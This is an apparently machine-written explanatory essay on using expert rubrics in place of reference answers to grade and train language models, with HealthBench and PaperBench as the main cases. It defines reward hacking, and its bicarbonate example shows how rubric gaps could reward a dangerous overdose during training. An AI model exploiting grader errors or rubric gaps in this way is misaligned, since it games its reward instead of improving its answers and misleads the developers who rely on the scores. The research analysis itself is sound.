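# Expert-written rubrics as partial substitutes for reference answers

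## Reference answers, rubrics and the graders that use them

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, answer many questions whose answers have no single correct wording, such as how to treat a patient or how to summarize a week of news. The people who build and test these models can grade an answer by comparing it with a *reference answer*, a complete answer treated as correct or good, or by using a *rubric*, a list of criteria for answers to one particular task. A *criterion* is a statement that an answer either meets or does not meet, and its *weight* is the number of points it carries. The *grader* decides which criteria an answer meets. Graders can be people, but in large-scale training they are usually language models, and many papers call them judges or verifiers.

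Developers use rubrics in the hope that a doctor or scientist can list what a good answer contains without also having to write the answer. HealthBench and PaperBench are two well-known collections that work this way. Physicians wrote the criteria in HealthBench, and those in PaperBench were developed with the researchers whose papers a model has to replicate.

Rubrics are older than language models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces them to educational measurement and sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Below, "rubric" means an atomic rubric unless the text says otherwise. *Holistic grading* means judging an answer as a whole with no rubric, and *pairwise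 comparison* means choosing the better of two answers. A rubric for a mathematical proof is called a *marking scheme*, and it gives points for steps and deducts them for faults.

### Why exact matching fails

The simplest way to use a reference answer is exact matching, in which a short program extracts the final answer and checks whether it equals the reference. This can fail even in mathematics. If the reference is "1/2", a program that compares characters rejects "0.5", although the two are equal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On mathematics problems, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers recognize only 86 to 93% of correct answers. On general-science questions, they recognize only 35 to 58%. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and had usually been rejected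 because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

Testing whether an answer equals the reference doesn't make sense for longer answers, and even a human who compares meanings can struggle. The Document Understanding Conference, an evaluation series for summarizing systems, asked human judges how much of one human-written reference summary each other summary covered. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, some human-written summaries scored as low as 0.1 and some machine summaries as high as 0.5. They attribute this to the lack of a single best summary, which means a good summary can differ from the reference in most of what it covers.

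However, reference answers remain useful when exact matching fails. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that BLEU, a simple measure of how much text two answers share, agreed with human preferences on general instructions about as well as strong reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. But text overlap can miss a decisive error, because changing a single number in a page of medical advice leaves almost all the words in place. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead gave the reference answer to a model grader, and training with that grader brought clear gains over training with a grader that had no reference. The baseline for a rubric is therefore a capable model with a good reference answer, which is much harder to match than a string comparison.

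### Earlier lists of required content

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, were already grading with yes-or-no criteria in 2003. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees had assessors grade answers to questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" An assessor listed "information nuggets", facts that a response either contains or lacks, and marked some as vital to a good definition. For Reeve, the vital ones were the acting career, the accident and the treatment. The share of vital nuggets a response contained could not be the whole score, because a system that returned the entire document collection would get full marks. Voorhees therefore added a crude but workable length penalty. A response was allowed 100 characters for each nugget it contained, and text beyond that allowance lowered its score.

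Nenkova and Passonneau built their list from several reference answers. Their Pyramid method breaks human summaries into units of content no larger than a clause and weights each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. In four summaries of reports on the Lockerbie bombing, the accusation against two Libyans appeared in all four and got a weight of 4, while the year of the indictment appeared in three and got a weight of 3. A summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible with the same number of units. Scores became stable only with five or more human summaries, so the method improved grading but required people to write more reference summaries.

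In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) later automated both steps. A language model extracted nuggets from relevant documents, then looked for them in each answer, using the finished list "like an answer key". The automatic scores ranked whole systems much as human assessors did, though the researchers report that agreement on individual questions still needs to improve.

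### From criteria to a score, and from a score to training

To turn a rubric into one number, a grader adds up the points the answer earns and divides by the points it could earn:

$$\text{rubric score} = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, c_k}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so an answer loses points for each fault. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1.

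Papers calculate the score differently. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a plain weighted sum without the division, which puts questions with long rubrics on a different scale from questions with short ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives positive credit for every fault an answer avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all weights. A more important difference is what the criteria require. A *presence criterion* requires an answer to include something, such as a fact or a warning, while an *absence criterion* requires it to avoid something, such as a false claim or padding.

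Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the model. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the grader gives each one a number, the *reward*. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A common procedure, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), measures each answer against the others in its group:

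$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread (in practice a tiny constant keeps the denominator above zero). Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Since only differences within the group count, a grader that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, but one that puts two answers in the wrong order pushes the model in the wrong direction. *Reward hacking* occurs when the model raises its reward without making the improvement the designers wanted.

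Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with GRPO on rubric scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, they point out that matching a known answer is a special case of rubric scoring. A rubric with one criterion of weight 1, "the answer matches the known answer", gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is correct, but only as a point about form, because the criterion contains the reference answer, which somebody must still write. A rubric begins to replace a reference answer only when a grader can apply its criteria without one.

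### A worked example: the bicarbonate question

The appendix of *Rubrics as Rewards* contains a medical question with both a reference answer and a rubric. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning his blood is far too acidic. His blood pH is 7.05 and his base deficit, a measure of how much alkali he lacks, is 40 milliequivalents per liter (mEq/L). How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours?

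The reference answer multiplies base deficit, body weight and 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. It then explains that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous, and recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours.

GPT-4o wrote the rubric from this reference answer. It was instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria, weighting essential points 5, important ones 3 or 4, optional ones 1 or 2, and common mistakes −1 or −2. No physician listed the criteria, but Gunjal and colleagues treat the reference answer as a stand-in for expert guidance.

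A model might instead give an answer that states the formula, shows the multiplication, and includes the patient's weight and blood values. The answer also notes that a base deficit of this size indicates severe acidosis and calls for cautious treatment. But it then recommends giving all 780 mEq within four hours, without mentioning partial correction or the risks of correcting too fast. The last two columns below show the points for this full-dose answer under two readings of the rubric.

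| Criterion, in short | Weight | In the reference answer | Full dose, lenient reading | Full dose, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × weight × 0.3 | 5 | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Explains that the first correction is only partial, to avoid overcorrection | 4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Shows step by step that the product is 780 mEq, before noting the adjusted dose for safety | 3 | Yes | 3 | 0 |
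| Mentions that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis requiring caution | 2 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Incorporates the weight and the pH, PCO2 and HCO3 values | 3 | Weight and pH only | 3 | 3 |
| Fault: does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | Fault absent | −1 | −1 |
| **Total, out of 22** | | | **12** | **9** |

The 780 mEq dose in this answer is dangerous. Hospira's US drug label for the injection, *Sodium Bicarbonate*, advises 2 to 5 mEq per kilogram over four to eight hours in acidosis less urgent than cardiac arrest. For this patient that is 130 to 325 mEq, so the answer's dose is more than twice the upper limit. Hospira says full correction within the first 24 hours is generally unwise and warns that overly aggressive treatment can make the blood too alkaline and raise its sodium too far.

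The two totals differ because of one criterion. A lenient grader awards 3 points because the answer lays out the multiplication in steps. A strict grader awards nothing because the criterion also requires the adjusted dose, which the answer never gives. The strict grader is right according to the criterion's wording. The lenient one has made a *grader error*, which means marking a criterion as met when the answer does not meet it, or as unmet when it does. Mahmoud and colleagues list this pattern, partial satisfaction of a criterion with several parts, among the recurring failures of model graders.

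A perfect grader would still give the dangerous answer 9 points out of 22, or 41%. This is a *rubric gap*, which occurs when something matters to the quality of the answer but no criterion covers it or the weights undervalue it. No criterion here lists the overdose as a fault. The instructions to GPT-4o describe an answer that misses an essential point as invalid, but such an answer loses only 5 points when the score is added up. Even an extra criterion against recommending the full dose, with the heaviest penalty the instructions allow, would take off only 2 more.

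The gap can also reverse the order of two answers. The one-sentence reply "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours" earns 5 points for the dose and loses 1 for leaving out the risks, for a total of 4 out of 22. The overdose answer scores higher under either reading. In a GRPO group of these two answers, the overdose would have an advantage of about +1 and the safe dose about −1, so training would make the overdose more likely.

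Other scoring rules change the totals only a little. Under the rule of Mahmoud and colleagues, the answer with the overdose scores 57% on the lenient reading and 43% on the strict one. With the weights Gunjal and colleagues used for explicit sums in training (1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for an avoided mistake), it scores 51% and 38%. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing a grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. Such a grader can mark the answer down further than any sum would, but only if it identifies the overdose as dangerous.

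Some of the rubric's flaws come from basing it on the reference answer. A dose of 250 mEq is within Hospira's range but fails the criterion of about 150 mEq, because the rubric copies the one figure in the reference answer. The rubric also disagrees with the reference answer in another place. The reference answer never gives the PCO2 or HCO3 values, so a strict grader would deduct 3 points and score it 19 out of 22.

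### What a rubric could replace

A rubric can partially substitute for a reference answer in writing, grading or training. In writing, the expert produces criteria instead of a full answer. In grading, the grader works from the criteria without seeing a reference answer, regardless of who wrote the criteria or how. In training, the rubric score serves as the reward in place of a comparison with the reference answer. The bicarbonate rubric can replace the reference answer in grading and training, but that answer still had to be written because GPT-4o needed it to produce the rubric.

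A less clear-cut example from the same appendix is a chemistry question that asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, with reasons and examples. The reference answer is a single sentence that names ethanol, but the rubric has seven criteria, including ones on the polarity of the two solvents and the effect of emulsifiers. The reference answer would earn 5 of the 24 points, so most of the rubric's content must have come from the question and from what the model already knew. A rubric can thus require far more than its reference answer contains, and the reference answer can't be used to check those additional criteria.

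The argument for replacing reference answers with expert-written rubrics depends on five premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The first four concern tasks for which an expert could have written an answer, and the fifth extends the argument to tasks for which no expert could.

1. **Criteria cost less to write than answers.** An expert can list what a good answer must contain in less time than it takes to compose one, even after counting the work of setting weights and checking the list.
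2. **Criteria carry enough of what the expert knows.** Someone who holds only the rubric can tell good answers from bad ones nearly as well as someone who holds a full answer. The bicarbonate rubric fails here, because its weights put an overdose above a safe dose.
3. **A model can apply the criteria.** A language model decides which of them an answer meets about as reliably as a qualified person would, including criteria with several parts.
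4. **The score still means something once a model trains on it.** Answers that score higher after training are better answers, and the model has not merely found the grader's errors or the rubric's gaps.
5. **Experts can write criteria where they could not write the answer.** A person may be able to state what a correct proof or a successful experiment must satisfy without being able to produce either.

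## How physicians and paper authors wrote the criteria for HealthBench and PaperBench

OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025 and HealthBench in May. In both, a language model grades long answers against criteria that experts wrote or checked, without a complete reference answer. Besides the criteria and the answer, a HealthBench grader receives only the conversation, while a PaperBench grader receives the research paper and sometimes extra notes that the tested model never gets.

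### What a HealthBench criterion looks like

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and a model has to write the next reply in each. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Every conversation has its own rubric, and *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Each HealthBench criterion is a statement worth between −10 and +10 points. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the benchmark, illustrates the format with a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. The sample rubric gives 7 points for instructions on safety monitoring, 6 for addressing the fear of needles, 5 for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, and 4 for advising her to consult her doctor about dosing. It deducts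 8 points for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly complex explanation.

A reply that meets all four positive criteria but invents a fact scores (22 − 8)/22, or 64%. A reply that explains why doctors prescribe insulin, invents a fact and meets no other criteria scores (5 − 8)/22, or −14%. A single reply can score below zero, but HealthBench clips the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1.

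HealthBench's range of points is symmetric, so a physician can deduct as much for a dangerous statement as any criterion can add. In the bicarbonate rubric, deductions were too small for any single fault to outweigh a correct formula.

OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 as the grader. For each criterion, the grader receives the conversation, the reply and the criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. Some criteria are easy to apply this way, such as whether a reply addresses a fear of needles. "Fabricates additional clinical information" is harder because the criterion doesn't contain the facts needed to identify a fabrication. The grader has to supply those facts itself, though a reference answer might have included some of them.

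OpenAI also sorted the criteria along five axes. Completeness accounts for 39% of them, accuracy for 33%, context awareness (such as asking for missing information) for 16%, communication quality for 8%, and following the user's instructions for 4%. Because the largest group rewards completeness, long replies have an advantage, which OpenAI later had to correct for.

### Criteria for one conversation and criteria for many

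Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation and can name a particular drug, symptom or question. The benchmark also has 34 *consensus criteria*, which describe behavior that matters in many conversations, such as how to respond to a possible emergency. Their wording was set before they were assigned to conversations. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *When Rubrics Fail* that a consensus criterion was added to a conversation's rubric only if at least two-thirds of the clinicians agreed. They count 8,053 appearances of consensus criteria in rubrics and 49,184 of conversation-specific ones. Consensus criteria therefore account for about one in seven appearances, and each is used in about 237 rubrics on average.

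A criterion that has to fit 237 conversations can't specify details such as a dose. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models classify the content of the consensus criteria as factual, procedural or normative, where normative means a judgment about what a good reply should do. By majority vote, 70% was normative, and the individual models' figures ranged from 71% to 91%. Several physicians had approved the criteria, but physicians who graded replies against them still disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

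A conversation-specific criterion can pass on an expert's knowledge as a fact for the grader to look for, while a consensus criterion describes good practice and leaves the grader to work out what that means for the patient. Farrow and colleagues found that more specific rubrics made the result depend less on how capable the grader was, as one would expect if the criteria supply knowledge that a weaker grader lacks.

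For ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark of 2,500 cases, Zheng and colleagues instead gave every case exactly 30 criteria of equal weight. In a pilot, shorter lists missed core content and longer ones spread the grading over minor details. They also kept an expert-reviewed reference answer for each case, which the rubric supplements. Equal weights avoid arguments about how many points a criterion deserves, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such weights don't reflect how serious different errors are.

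*GAPS* (2025), which presents a benchmark with criteria generated from clinical guidelines, fairly objects that physicians wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent rationale, and that nothing formally links those criteria to medical evidence. The weights do reflect seriousness, but one physician could give an omission 3 points and another could give it 8, and a reader of the rubric could not tell why.

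HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI added in 2026, uses conversations that physicians wrote with ChatGPT for Clinicians. At least three physicians wrote and repeatedly adjudicated each rubric in three phases, according to the abstract on Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional* page. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compares the collection's 1,135 criteria with authoritative guidelines. It sets aside 150 criteria on matters such as formatting and finds a supporting passage for 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%. Guidelines contradicted 28 criteria and did not cover 67, and for the last 9 the guideline reported a lack of evidence or consensus. A language model did most of this matching, with manual checks. The physicians' criteria thus mostly agree with published guidance, but the audit did not assess their weights.

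### PaperBench's tree of requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent, a model that can write and run code by itself, can replicate machine-learning papers. It uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent receives each paper but not its rubric, and it may not use the authors' code. It must submit its own code with a script that produces the results. OpenAI then runs the script on a fresh machine so that the grader can tell results the code produces from numbers the agent typed in.

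The rubric for each paper is a tree. The top level is a statement such as "The core contributions of the paper have been reproduced", and each level below breaks the statements above it into smaller requirements. The splitting stops when an expert who knows the paper could check a requirement in under 15 minutes. These final requirements, called *leaves*, correspond to the criteria in a HealthBench rubric. One leaf, for a paper on reinforcement learning, requires code that rescales a reward to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 32 and rounds down.

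The grader passes or fails each leaf. The score of any larger requirement is then the weighted average of the scores of its parts:

$$s(n) = \frac{\sum_{m} w_m\, s(m)}{\sum_{m} w_m}$$

Here $s(n)$ is the score of requirement $n$, the sums run over the parts $m$ directly below it, and $w_m$ is the weight of part $m$. A leaf scores 1 or 0, and the score at the top is the replication score. A leaf's effect on that score is its share of the weight in its group, multiplied by the share of each group above it. For example, a leaf with a quarter of the weight in a group that has half the weight at the top is worth an eighth of the total.

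The tree keeps long lists of requirements from dominating a paper's score. Of the 8,316 leaves in PaperBench, 1,963 belong to a single paper on neural networks that solve physics equations, and 1,815 of those check that some step has run. These checks would account for 92% of the paper's score in a flat list with equal weights, but the weights above them in the tree limit their share. Unlike HealthBench, PaperBench has no deductions, so its score is the weighted proportion of requirements that a submission meets.

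There are three kinds of leaves. The table shows how many there are of each kind, how accurately the automated grader judges each kind, and the scores of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Kind of leaf | What the grader decides | Number of leaves | Grader accuracy (F1) | o1's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the source code appear to implement the requirement correctly? | 3,674 | 0.72 | 43.3% |
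| Execution | Did the required step happen when the script ran? | 4,076 | 0.82 | 4.5% |
| Result match | Does the output support the result in the paper? | 566 | 0.94 | 0.0% |

For a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget, a code leaf requires code that generates and grades predictions on a certain dataset. An execution leaf requires that an evaluation of the forecasting method has been run and its scores recorded. A result leaf requires those scores to show that the method does worse without one of its components.

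Result leaves would be enough in principle, because replicating a paper means matching its results. Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds to give partial credit, without which most 2025 agents would have scored close to zero. Code leaves would also be enough in principle, since fully correct code produces the right results, but nobody can reliably tell whether code is fully correct without running it.

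### From the engineers' draft to the author's sign-off

OpenAI's engineers, not the papers' authors, wrote the first version of each rubric. They began by using GPT-4o to filter out unsuitable papers, such as those that needed several machines, closed models like GPT-4 or new data from human participants. After reading the remaining candidates, they approached 42 authors, of whom 20 agreed to help. Each rubric then went through the same steps, which took several weeks per paper:

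1. Two research engineers read the paper and drafted the rubric.
2. The team reviewed and revised its structure and content over several rounds.
3. One of the paper's original authors, working under a formal agreement, checked the rubric for mistakes and answered questions about unclear methods or results. This often took several rounds too.
4. The team recorded the author's clarifications in a separate document, the *addendum*, and the rubric received its final sign-off.

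In PaperBench, a paper's author mainly contributed corrections and explanations. This is a sensible use of a busy expert's time, but it limits what we can learn from PaperBench about replacing reference answers. The engineers worked from a finished paper that already described its methods and results. HealthBench is a closer test of whether experts can list criteria without an answer at hand, because its physicians worked from a conversation.

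Although a paper author signed off on each rubric, Starace and colleagues write that many other rubrics for the same papers would be no less valid. Replicating a paper is an underspecified task, and the rubric reflects an agreement about what matters and how much. The complaint that *GAPS* makes about HealthBench could also be made about PaperBench, although PaperBench at least has the judgment of someone who did the original work.

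### The addendum and the notes for the grader

Research papers often leave out details that a replicator needs. The addendum supplies them in the author's words or states that a part of the paper is out of scope, and both the agent and the grader receive it. Where necessary, OpenAI also wrote a *judge-only addendum* containing reference information that only the grader receives.

For some papers, a grader with the criteria, the public addendum and the paper itself still lacked information it needed, so OpenAI supplied reference material in a judge-only addendum. The rubrics for those papers were therefore only a partial substitute for reference material.

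PaperBench's grader is instructed to treat the paper as the "ground truth" for what counts as a correct implementation. Before it examines the submission for a leaf of the rubric, it has to read the relevant passages and describe what a correct solution would look like. For example, one requirement is that the agent has fine-tuned the model GPT-2 XL with the settings listed in Section B.1 of the paper. A grader could not apply this requirement without that section, because it contains the values to check against.

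PaperBench's rubrics replace one reference answer, the authors' code, but they depend on another document that contains much of what a reference answer would. In the bicarbonate example, the criterion includes the figure of 150 mEq, so a grader can apply it without consulting anything else. Many PaperBench leaves instead indicate only where to find such a figure.

### How closely the automated grader matched people

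A person needs tens of hours to grade one replication attempt, so PaperBench uses a model instead. The model grades each leaf separately. When a submission is too long to read in full, the model ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten.

To test this grader, Starace and colleagues collected partial replications of five papers, one from outside the main set of 20. They wrote some from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the researchers treated these grades as correct. They measured the grader's agreement with people using F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if the grader passes few leaves that people failed and misses few that people passed. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 and became the standard grader. The larger o1 scored 0.84 at more than ten times the cost, GPT-4o scored 0.73, and random grading scored 0.49.

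Starace and colleagues conclude that o3-mini is a reasonable stand-in for a human grader, though less accurate than an expert. That seems right on average, but the grader's accuracy varied across the rubric. It was best on result leaves, with an F1 of 0.94, and worst on code leaves, with 0.72. Agents in 2025 earned almost all of their points on code leaves, so the grader was least reliable on the part of the rubric that separated one agent from another. The test also did not include submissions designed to fool the grader, and Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes.

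### When part of the rubric stands in for all of it

Running a submission takes expensive hardware, so OpenAI also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips this step and grades only the code leaves. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. The Code-Dev score is a limited guide to the full score because the two were only weakly correlated. For o1 the correlation was 0.48, where 1 would mean that either score could be calculated exactly from the other and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

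The squared correlation is 0.23, so code-only scores account for about a quarter of the variation in full scores. Starace and colleagues fitted a line in which the full score equals 0.45 times the code-only score plus 5 percentage points. For a code-only score of 43.4%, the line predicts 24.5%, almost exactly o1's actual average. But a fitted line always passes through the averages, so this match doesn't show how well the code-only version predicts the result on any one paper.

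Chance may explain some of the weak correlation, because attempts by the same agent at the same paper varied widely. On the paper about physics equations, o1 scored 21%, 0% and 29% in its three runs. Papers also differ in the share of rubric leaves that concern code, which is 6% for the physics paper and 95% for the paper on forgetting. Even so, a developer who used the code-only score to choose between two attempts would often choose wrongly. OpenAI recommends this score only as a preliminary and noisy indication.

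Keeping only the easily graded criteria to save effort changes what the score measures. The code leaves are easy to check because nothing has to run, but that also means they can't show whether the code works.

Starace and colleagues tried another way to shorten the rubric, merging all the leaves below a certain depth while keeping their content. The grader then gives each merged group a single mark between 0 and 1. On one submission, merging everything below the third level gave nearly the same score as the full rubric at a tenth of the cost. They describe the result as preliminary and say the method did poorly in other cases. If the result holds up, it would support their suggestion that more reliable graders need less detailed rubrics. PaperBench's thousands of leaves would then partly reflect the limits of the graders of 2025.

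### Why the authors' own code would not get full marks

The original code for almost all of the papers is online, but Starace and colleagues did not expect it to serve as a reference answer that would score 100%. They found that it is often incomplete or contains bugs, and it also lacks the script that PaperBench requires.

The bugs and missing experiments matter more than the missing script, which is only a matter of format and could be added by any competent programmer. Because of them, the best existing answer falls short of what the paper describes. A grader that compared submissions with this code could mark an agent down for fixing a bug or including an experiment that the code lacks. A rubric based on the paper would give credit for both.

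The boric acid rubric also required far more than its reference answer supplied, but nobody with relevant expertise had confirmed that the extra criteria belonged in it. In PaperBench, an author of the paper had checked the extra criteria, which makes it more plausible that the rubric is right and the existing code is deficient. But without an answer that earns full marks, nobody has shown that all the requirements can be met together, and when every agent fails a leaf, the leaf itself may be flawed.

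A newer benchmark, FrontierCS 2, does use the authors' code as a reference. Researchers at Berkeley took the code of 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that implements each paper's main contribution. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) explains that an agent must then write a replacement that beats the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of them. Because the agent has to beat the reference, flaws in the original don't count against an agent that improves on it. This design works only where one piece of code can be measurably better than another at the same job, and much of what PaperBench checks, such as whether an agent ran the right comparison, can't be measured that way.

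### Where the two benchmarks stand in late 2026

The original PaperBench scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the main 2025 test, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, or 24.4% when the researchers stopped it from finishing early, and machine-learning PhDs did better than o1 on the papers where the two were compared at length. A 2026 entry on LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 at 63.5%. The page doesn't specify whether this is for the full benchmark or the code-only version, and the two versions differ too much for the figure to be compared with o1's scores.

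*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to other sciences, testing agents on 93 replication tasks from 12 research areas. It is a separate benchmark from a different group, so its scores don't continue the PaperBench series. The best agent, identified as GPT-6 Astra in a Chinese news report (量子位, *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？*, 2026), earned 59.08% in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 papers (13.98%). Wu and colleagues found that agents often built plausible models and ran simulations but were weakest at validating the results. The agents of 2025 had also earned their points before the results stage, so partial credit still needs careful interpretation even though agents are now much stronger.

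Starace and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could not write reliable rubrics from start to finish. By August 2026, Hughes was using automatically generated rubrics to train an agent to replicate papers, and reported in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that grades from these rubrics agreed with human assessments of replication quality. If such rubrics prove as good as the ones paper authors approved, replication tasks may no longer require the weeks of work behind each PaperBench rubric, because the paper itself supplies so much of the rubric's content.

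HealthBench remains in regular use and has a section in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant scored 51.4 out of 100 on HealthBench, 22.9 on a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and 38.4 on HealthBench Professional. It scored 94.7 on the subset that uses only consensus criteria, and the three preceding models in its series scored within half a point of it. The criteria with the broadest approval from physicians therefore no longer distinguish between these models, but the large set of criteria specific to one conversation still does.

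OpenAI now adjusts the scores in that document for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria even if the extra text is of little use. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points on HealthBench, and shorter replies gain at the same rate. OpenAI estimated this rate by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. On the consensus subset the rate is only 0.20 points, perhaps because models already meet nearly all of those criteria. Voorhees's length allowance for nuggets was an earlier correction of this kind. In both cases, the list of required content could not penalize padding by itself, so the designers corrected for it separately.

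HealthBench results have differed between runs that used the same physician-written criteria, so comparisons over time need caution. In December 2025, Inspect Evals graded replies to 250 HealthBench conversations with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI's o3 scored 50.5%, compared with 60% in the original paper. On the consensus criteria, a rerun in February 2026 gave o1 an error rate of 20% instead of 8%. The choice of grader is an obvious possible cause, although the three inexpensive graders that Inspect Evals compared showed no significant difference in their agreement with physicians.

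## Whether criteria are cheaper to write than answers

PaperBench and HealthBench both took a great deal of expert work before a model could grade anything. Whether that work saved money depends on which costs one counts. An expert writes the rubric or the reference answer once, a grader assesses every new answer, and somebody has to keep the material current. The first two costs add up to

$$C = W + n\,g$$

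where $W$ is the cost of writing, $n$ is the number of answers graded and $g$ is the cost of grading each one. Upkeep adds a further writing cost whenever someone revises or replaces the material. The premise that criteria cost less to write than answers concerns only $W$. Developers pay the whole of $C$, so a rubric that is expensive to write can still save money if it makes grading cheap enough.

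### A worked case with PaperBench's numbers

Starace and colleagues report that a PaperBench rubric and its addendum took "many tens of hours" of labor. If that was 50 hours at $100 an hour, $W$ is $5,000. They use the same hourly rate to price human grading, and it is close to market rates. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data for AI developers, claims to pay an average of $86 an hour. Advertised rates run from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts.

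The automated grader costs about $66 per submission. Starace and colleagues estimate that a human grader would take 12 hours and cost $1,200, which may be too low given the tens of hours they report elsewhere.

| Submissions graded per paper | Total with model grader | Per submission | Total with human grader | Per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,066 | $5,066 | $6,200 | $6,200 |
| 5 | $5,330 | $1,066 | $11,000 | $2,200 |
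| 32 | $7,112 | $222 | $43,400 | $1,356 |
| 100 | $11,600 | $116 | $125,000 | $1,250 |

The third row is close to what happened, since OpenAI made 646 runs on 20 papers for its published results, or about 32 per paper. At that volume the rubric costs about $156 per submission. Using o1 as the grader, at $830 per submission, would bring the total for 32 submissions to $31,560, including the rubric, with almost no gain in accuracy.

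The human grader in this table also works from the rubric, so the difference between the two totals comes from using a model instead of a person. The rubric contributes to the saving only if the model couldn't grade well without it. If experts could grade a submission in 12 hours without a rubric, the rubric and model grader would become cheaper than expert grading from the fifth submission onward.

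### The cost of producing the answer

To have people replicate the papers, Starace and colleagues recruited eight participants who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people attempted each paper, and after a week only the best attempt continued. On three papers, these best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours. At $100 an hour, 48 hours of work would cost $4,800, about as much as the rubric, and would buy less than half of a replication. The remaining work was probably harder, because the same attempts scored 72.4% on code requirements and only 8.9% on matching the paper's results. The 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended, so participants worked somewhat less than that.

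On these figures, a rubric is cheaper than a full replication. The $5,000 excludes the cost of the original research, which the rubric drew on, but the comparison is fair for replication because the PhDs also had the finished paper, along with the author's clarifications. It doesn't extend to a new research question, where the person writing the rubric would have no paper to divide into requirements.

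Two benchmarks for deep research, in which AI systems search the web and write long reports, suggest how much time a finished answer can save in writing criteria. People wrote and reviewed all the criteria in *ResearchRubrics* (2025). According to the survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues, this took more than 2,800 hours for about 2,600 criteria, or roughly 65 minutes each. DeepResearch Bench II started from investigative articles that experts had already written. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), its developers extracted criteria from the articles automatically, revised them by hand and then spent more than 400 hours on expert review. That is about two and a half minutes for each of 9,430 criteria. The 25-fold difference exaggerates the saving, because software produced the first draft and the 400 hours cover only the expert review.

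### What the published figures include

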